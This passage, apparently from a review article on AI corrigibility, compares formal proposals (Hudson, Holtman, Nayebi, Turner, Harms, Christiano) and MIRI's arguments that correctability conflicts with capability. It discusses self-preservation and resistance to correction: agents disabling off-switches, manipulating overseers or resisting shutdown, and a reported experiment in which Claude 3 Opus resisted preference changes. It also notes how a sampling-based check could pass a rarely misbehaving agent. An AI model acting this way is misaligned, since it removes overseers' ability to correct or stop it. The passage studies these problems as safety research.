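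| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The transformed agent does the task and lets the human stop it. The free option to reject updates is essential because without it, the original agent's best choice would be to disable the switch, and the transformed agent would copy that choice. An agent that wants to avoid updates can use the option instead of sabotaging anything, and the bonus then gives it a reason not to use the option.

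Turner's bonus rewarded an agent for having been corrected, which gave it a reason to provoke corrections. Hudson's bonus avoids this because the agent receives it for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives. Nayebi's argument about tampering does not directly apply to Hudson's agent, since the argument assumes an agent that cares about later rewards.

Hudson assumes that the original goal does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. For the transformed agent to perform as well as the original, the rest of the world must respond to what the agent does and not to which goal it has. This assumption resembles Holtman's constraint, and it fails if people inspect the agent's goal and treat the agent accordingly. Interfering with the update channel must also use up some resource, because otherwise the agent would be indifferent to blocking signals. The transformation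 preserves the original goal's other incentives, including any incentive for manipulation that helps with the task.

Hudson's claim that the agent loses no performance is relative to an agent that can refuse all updates. An agent that planned for an expected shutdown would sometimes get more done than either of them. In the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, the claim is that the transformed goals perform best among corrigible goals. The two are consistent because the definition of corrigible goals excludes agents that plan around updates.

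Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds, covering both shutdown and major changes of goal, and reports that agents learned the transformed goals effectively and behaved as intended. For the 2026 version, Hudson also described such goals in the prompts of language models writing code. According to its summary, systems with the transformed goals accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update came. The language-model tests show that models can act on such a goal when the prompt describes it, but they provide little evidence that training would give a model that goal, since a plain instruction to allow shutdown already changed most models' behaviour in the maths experiments.

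### Why nobody can check every agent

Even if corrigible agents are possible, someone may need to check whether a particular agent is corrigible, for example after an attacker has modified it. Nayebi proves that no computer program can do this correctly for every agent and environment. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every program. For any program $P$, we can build an agent that does nothing but run $P$ and, if $P$ ever stops, disables its off-switch. This agent eventually violates corrigibility if and only if $P$ stops. A program that could correctly test every agent for corrigibility would therefore solve the halting problem.

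This result implies that the property used in the proof is consistent, and it does not make corrigibility inconsistent. A property can be undecidable only if some agents have it and others don't. If no agent could have it, a program that always answered "no" would be a correct test. In the proof, the agents that have the property are those whose program never stops.

People can still verify particular agents, even though no general test exists. The undecidability result applies to a checker that has to handle any agent it is given. No method can decide for every program whether it stops, but anyone can see that a program that only prints one word will stop. Similarly, a designer can write an agent in a form that makes a proof possible, as Holtman and Nayebi try to do.

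The problem also becomes decidable if the checker only has to look a fixed number of steps ahead. If the agent and its environment make finitely many random choices in that time, the checker can go through every possible sequence of events. This can take an extremely long time, since 100 coin tosses have about $10^{30}$ possible outcomes. Nayebi claims there is a much faster test that runs many simulations and adds noise to the results to protect private data.

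However, an agent is safe in that claim only if its probability of a violation is zero, whereas the test passes any agent whose estimated probability is below 1/4. An agent that disables its off-switch in one run out of ten would usually pass. A stricter threshold would help, but simulations can't distinguish a very small probability from zero. A checker needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of detecting a violation by an agent that misbehaves once in a thousand runs, and an agent with no violations in those runs may still misbehave more rarely than that.

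## One concept or several

The proofs about Holtman's, Nayebi's and Hudson's agents use different definitions of corrigibility, and Carey and Everitt define a related property. Proving that one of these definitions is consistent establishes the coherence of corrigibility only if the definition captures what people meant by the word.

### What a proof about corrigibility covers

Turner and Holtman argued about this in 2021. Holtman had claimed in the abstract of his 2019 paper that a safety layer adds corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced" utility maximisers, which both Turner and Yudkowsky thought was a very large claim. Turner objected that if it held for the ordinary meaning of corrigibility, he could give AIXI (a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power) any goal, add the layer, and be sure that it would never get in people's way. He thought Holtman had instead proved that an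 agent satisfies a formal property, which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations. In his own work, Turner calls the quantity he defines "POWER" and argues separately that it is a reasonable proxy for power.

Holtman agreed with most of this. The paper defines corrigibility by its six requirements, and its abstract limits the result to "non-hostile universes". Holtman thought it was normal in mathematics to use a word both informally and for a defined property, and had assumed that readers would take "corrigibility" to mean the 2015 list. In late 2019 Holtman found that people used the word to mean many different things, and has mostly avoided it since.

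They also disagreed about a concrete case. Turner asked how an agent that receives only a yes-or-no signal from its button could tell a person pressing it from a rock falling on it. Holtman's agent stops whenever the button is pressed, whatever pressed it, because Holtman doesn't trust a learned classifier to tell people from rocks in every emergency and would rather accept an occasional needless stop. Turner had in mind an agent that defers to people because it recognises that its motives may be flawed beyond repair. He admitted that he wouldn't know how to begin formalising this, and neither would Holtman, who had formalised indifference instead.

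Turner is right that a proof covers only the property it defines, but the same limit applies to his own negative result, which shows that no fixed ranking of end states can satisfy a property he defined. Holtman's proof still bears on whether the 2015 requirements are consistent. However, Soares and colleagues offered those requirements as a minimum, so an agent could meet them all and still not be corrigible. Any further requirements depend on the idea behind the list.

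### Four ideas of a correctable agent

The 2015 idea concerns how an agent reasons. An agent that wants to deceive its programmers is not corrigible, even if it can't find a way to do so, because a corrigible agent reasons as if it were incomplete and possibly flawed in dangerous ways. Yudkowsky later suggested that one attitude could produce all the listed behaviours. The agent would understand that it is flawed, that its methods for fixing itself may be flawed too, and that the programmers are less so. It would let them correct it rather than work out the ideal correction and carry it out itself. Formalising this attitude became known as the hard problem of corrigibility.

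Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the word more broadly in *Corrigibility* (2017). His corrigible agent helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed, and helps them stay in control. He expects these properties in an "act-based" agent, which tries to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences. Such an agent shuts down because the overseer wants it to, so it needs no compensating term. It also doesn't need to understand people very well, since even a crude model of a person is enough to predict that someone who presses an off-switch wants the machine off.

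Christiano contrasts this with an agent that shares its overseer's long-term values and defers only as a means to them. A slight difference in values would turn that agent into an adversary. He sees the same weakness in the CIRL framework, where the agent may infer values slightly different from those the overseer would endorse on reflection. The act-based agent tolerates small errors better. Even if it knows its overseer's preferences only roughly, it can tell that she would want it to know them better, so it helps her improve it and builds successors that do the same. Christiano describes this as a broad basin in which an agent that starts close enough to corrigibility moves closer.

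Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal. In *0. CAST*, his 2024 overview of the proposal, he describes corrigibility as a single, intuitive property that generates obedience, caution, transparency and willingness to be shut down. Unlike Christiano, he doesn't expect it to emerge from training an agent to satisfy people's preferences. Suppose an overseer wishes on Monday that she will want to exercise on Tuesday, but doesn't trust the agent to alter her brain. Harms thinks an agent that serves her preferences might alter it anyway, whereas a corrigible one would wait for instructions. Christiano could answer that her mistrust is also a preference.

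Turner's account is about influence. A policy is corrigible if it allows itself to be modified and does not manipulate the person who modifies it. He measures this at time $t$ by how much the human's policy could affect the AI's policy at a later time $n$:

$$\max_{p(\pi^H_t)} I\left(\pi^H_t;\, \pi^{AI}_n \mid s_t, \pi^{AI}_t\right).$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, and $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the human's policy reveals about the AI's later policy. The maximum is taken across all probability distributions over human policies. If eight human policies would lead to eight different later policies for the agent, the agent scores 3 bits. An agent that people can only leave running or switch off scores 1 bit, and an agent that nobody can influence scores 0.

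This formula captures openness to change better than it captures the ban on manipulation. Suppose the agent responds properly to seven of the eight human policies, but manipulates a person who has the eighth policy into a choice that one of the others would have made. The agent still scores $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits, even if its real overseer has the eighth policy, because the maximum does not depend on which policy she actually has.

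### Harms's measure of power

Harms also tried to turn his idea into a formula. On his account, people have power if their values affect the world through their actions. In a simplified version where orders reveal values, a person's power is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\left[v(f(v', v)) - v(f(v', v'))\right].$$

We draw two sets of values, $v$ and $v'$, independently from a fixed distribution. The agent brings about the outcome $f(v', v)$ when the person's actual values are $v'$ but her order expresses $v$. We score that outcome by $v$ and subtract the value of what would have happened if the order had expressed $v'$.

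Suppose a person likes either tea or coffee, with equal probability. Her favourite is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 0. The agent could also burn her house down, which is worth −100 whichever drink she likes.

| Agent | First term | Second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves what she orders | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Reads her face and serves her favourite, whatever she orders | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Serves what she orders if it isn't her favourite, and otherwise burns the house down | −45 | −100 | 55 |

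The second row shows the result Harms wanted. The person gets her favourite drink but has no power, because her order makes no difference. People usually order what they like, so the agent in the third row burns the house down almost every time, yet the formula gives it the highest score. Harms noticed the problem in 2025 while working on a toy example, and *0. CAST* now carries a note that the formalism "failed catastrophically".

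Without the subtracted term, the obedient agent again scores highest, with 10 against 5 and −45. But if the person's order were unclear, the agent might then do what suits most possible values, such as accumulating power until she clarified what she meant. Harms concluded that it was best to discard the formalism.

He had already criticised another part of it. To prevent brainwashing, the full measure multiplies the agent's contribution to people's power by how similar their values are to what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. This penalises an agent for discussing the history of philosophy with someone who learns from it. It also discourages the agent from protecting people against propaganda, because the propaganda would have changed their values if the agent had done nothing. Inaction is therefore a poor baseline for the measure, which needs one just as the ban on affecting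 the button does.

This failure shows that one definition does not capture the intended concept. Harms needed an informal idea of the concept that was clear enough to judge the definition against. But he admits that this idea relies on a notion of manipulation that he could not define properly.

### Cases that separate the accounts

The accounts agree about many agents, such as one that destroys its off-switch. The following cases are harder.

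| Agent | 2015 ordinary-language list | Christiano | Harms | Turner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button, but shows its overseer only results that make her want to keep it running | No | No, if she would object | No | No |
| Keeps working after a rock falls on the button | Yes | Yes, if she wants it to | Unclear | Yes |
| Helps its overseer, but resists a shutdown that she orders by mistake | No | Depends on what counts as her preference | No | No |
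| Never interferes, but doesn't mention that the button is broken | No | No, if she would want to know | No | Yes |
| Obeys the button, but otherwise reads her wishes and ignores her orders | Yes | Yes, if she likes this | No | Partly |

On all four accounts, the agent that steers its overseer is not corrigible, at least if she would object. But it can still satisfy Holtman's and Hudson's definitions when the steering also helps with the task. So on any of the four accounts, a proof that such a definition is consistent shows the coherence of only part of corrigibility.

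In the rock case, the agent receives the signal for correction, but nobody has tried to stop it. The 2015 list, as stated in ordinary language, therefore allows it to carry on. Holtman's agent stops. Harms's agent would perhaps stop and report the accident, since people can easily restart it, but his account doesn't settle the matter.

When an overseer deliberately but mistakenly orders a shutdown, whether Christiano's account requires the agent to stop depends on what "preference" means. The agent must stop if it means what she wants now, but may carry on if it means what she would want if she knew what the agent knows. In the second case, the agent begins to resemble those that stop deferring once they are confident enough. Christiano's reason for focusing on short-term preferences suggests that he means what she wants now. Harms says explicitly that an agent is not corrigible if it reads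 people's innermost desires and therefore ignores an order to shut down.

The broken button raises the question of whether a corrigible AI must actively help people shut it down. The 2015 list requires the AI to at least report the fault, but a later version of the MIRI list made such help optional because people might prefer an AI that is passive about its own shutdown. Harms thinks that aiming for passivity won't work. Turner's verbal definition permits an agent that stays silent about the fault, but his formula gives that agent a low score if the button was the only way to influence it.

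Harms differs from the rest most clearly on the last agent. This agent gives the overseer everything she wants and stops when she presses the button, so it meets the criteria in the 2015 list, which cover only correction. In Harms's view, she has lost control of everything except shutdown. Turner's formula gives the agent 1 bit, for the button.

The accounts therefore all rule out resisting deliberate correction or manipulating the people who make it. They differ on how much the agent must do to help, and on whether it should respond to what people say or to what they want. A formal agent could settle whether one of these versions is consistent without settling whether the others are.

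### Why MIRI calls corrigibility "anti-natural"

Even if everyone accepted one version of corrigibility, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI would expect it to fit badly with intelligence. The 2025 post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* collects their reasons from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

One reason is that an agent has an incentive to protect its current goal. Someone offered a pill that would make them enjoy murder would refuse it, because they don't want murders to happen, even if they would enjoy them after taking it. Similarly, an AI that wants titanium cubes has a reason to keep wanting them, even if it doesn't care about its goals as such, because an agent that wants cubes tends to produce more of them. According to the post, informed people predicted this in the 2000s, and a 2024 experiment confirmed it when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus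 resisted changes to its preferences.

Another reason is that an AI capable of solving hard problems must find plans that nobody anticipated and get around obstacles, and an overseer's restrictions are obstacles too. Designers could make an exception for when people correct the AI, but MIRI expects the exception to be fragile because the rest of the AI's problem-solving works against it. Training may also produce a rough substitute for corrigibility that looks right in tests but fails once the AI becomes more capable.

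MIRI's researchers also cite their own failures as evidence. They held workshops for mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, on how to build an agent that lets people switch it from one utility function to another. Nobody had a really good idea. The researchers argue that if there were a natural way for an AI to be correctable, a simple version of it might have appeared in these toy models. Without a description of it, trainers don't know what they are aiming for, just as someone who knows only that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16 doesn't yet know what addition is.

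The argument from failed workshops is the weakest of these. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* itself grants that researchers have worked on the problem far less than on string theory. It also expresses regret for framing the problem as a choice between normal operation and shutdown, and now describes it as building an agent that can incorporate one more yes-or-no answer from people into its preferences. The agent must not remove the mechanism for doing so, manipulate the answer, or work out where all the answers will lead and then ignore people who say they made a mistake. This is closer to the general idea of correction, and building an agent that merely stops when someone presses a button would not solve it.

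None of these reasons shows that corrigibility is logically contradictory. MIRI's claim is about the difficulty of working against a tendency, as a pump does when it moves water uphill. The post calls it "highly likely" that an attempt to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will break one or both properties. It also suggests that corrigibility may be useful to researchers many decades from now, which would make no sense if no possible agent could have it.

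"Anti-natural" can also mean either that corrigibility conflicts with drives that help with almost any goal, such as the drives to stay on and gain resources, or that it has no simple mathematical description. The example of titanium cubes supports only the first claim, and the workshops mainly support the second. An idea could be simple to describe and still conflict with those drives.

### A simple core, and goals that are not about outcomes

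Yudkowsky suspects that corrigibility has a simple core. Christiano agrees in the sense that corrigible behaviour should be easy to learn, but doubts that anyone will find a specification that is both simple and useful for writing algorithms. He gives about even odds that there is a clean concept that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems. Yudkowsky would not rely on the core unless people could formalise and check it, because an AI might apply it in extreme ways once it became more intelligent. Christiano doesn't accept this argument because he expects the principle to shape how the AI reasons without the AI ever considering it explicitly.

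Harms accepts much of the charge about drives and tries to remove their source by making corrigibility an agent's only goal. If the agent also wanted cubes, that desire would give it reasons to avoid correction that it would otherwise lack. *0. CAST* describes corrigibility as nearly unique among goals in being useful without protecting itself. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, the source of the example about drawing cats, applies the proposal to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems.

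The proposal helps only if training gives an agent this goal and no others. Harms, like Christiano, hoped that an almost corrigible agent would help people correct its remaining flaws. But he also thought the opposing drives might make it less corrigible over time, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), a recorded discussion with Harms, the former MIRI researcher Jeremy Gillen doubted that the approach would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early enough try.

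Gillen also persuaded Harms that the picture of a basin hides a difficulty, because two minds may behave almost equally well yet be built very differently. If no neural network could be perfectly corrigible, for example, small adjustments could not make a nearly corrigible one perfectly corrigible, and its developers would need a new kind of system. Harms still favours his proposal, but he now expects developers to run out of visible faults to fix long before the agent is reliably corrigible, unless they have a much better theory of how minds work.

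Another reply is that MIRI's argument applies to agents that care about the state of the world, and an agent might care about something else. Christiano describes an approval-directed agent, which picks the action its overseer would rate highest. Suppose an agent expects an outcome worth 10 if it disables its off-switch and 6 if it doesn't. An agent that maximises the value of outcomes disables the switch. An approval-directed agent leaves the switch alone if its overseer would rate disabling it 2 and leaving it alone 8, and its calculation includes no reward for still being on later.

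This moves the difficulty to predicting approval. The agent might find an action that its overseer would rate highly only because she misunderstands it. Christiano thinks that recognising whether a plan misleads someone is much easier than inventing a deceptive plan, and that agents will get better at recognising deception as they become more capable. He grants that learned corrigibility can fail in situations unlike those in training, and that it doesn't protect against such failures. MIRI's researchers could add that an agent limited to plans its overseer can judge may miss the unexpected solutions that make a very capable AI valuable.

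Harms would keep a utility function but base it on whether the agent has maintained the right relationship with its overseers, rather than on whether someone presses the button. He considers this compatible with the VNM axioms. Thornley replied that any agent can satisfy the axioms if its preferences are over rich enough objects, such as whole trajectories, and that the harder task is to train such complicated preferences reliably. Neither suggests that the preferences are impossible.

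### Accepting constraints one could overcome

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, raises a different charge. The paper asks whether an AI far more intelligent than people could hold a limited role in governing them. It calls corrigibility the "most paradoxical" requirement for such a role, because a corrigible superintelligent agent accepts constraints that it could overcome. Rost sees three ways this might happen:

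- The agent values accepting the constraints, which restates the problem of aligning it with human values.
- Its architecture makes circumvention impossible however intelligent it is, which nobody has demonstrated.
- It isn't capable enough to circumvent the constraints, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent.

There may be a fourth way, in which the agent concludes by its own reasoning that it governs better if people trust it.

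The description is consistent, though it sounds paradoxical, because an agent can have the ability to do something and still choose not to. Rost uses Cincinnatus as a human example. In 458 BC, Rome gave him the full powers of a dictator for up to six months. He resolved the military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. His resignation was an acceptance of the limits on his power because he may have been able to keep it. An agent that cannot get around its constraints doesn't accept them in this sense, so the second and third ways describe containment more than corrigibility.

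Letting the agent value the constraints still leaves an alignment problem, but it may be smaller than the problem of teaching the agent everything people care about, as Christiano and Harms both hope. The fourth way is less secure. An agent that defers because trust is useful may stop deferring when trust stops being useful, and Christiano warned about this kind of corrigibility.

Cincinnatus is a weak precedent here because we can't tell which kind of reason he acted on. According to Rost, the Roman arrangement worked while the dictator's advantage was limited, his community expected him to step down, and he would have suffered if he hadn't. A superintelligent agent might meet none of these conditions. Rost therefore classes the failure of corrigibility as contingent on technical progress and open to dispute, rather than as an impossibility.
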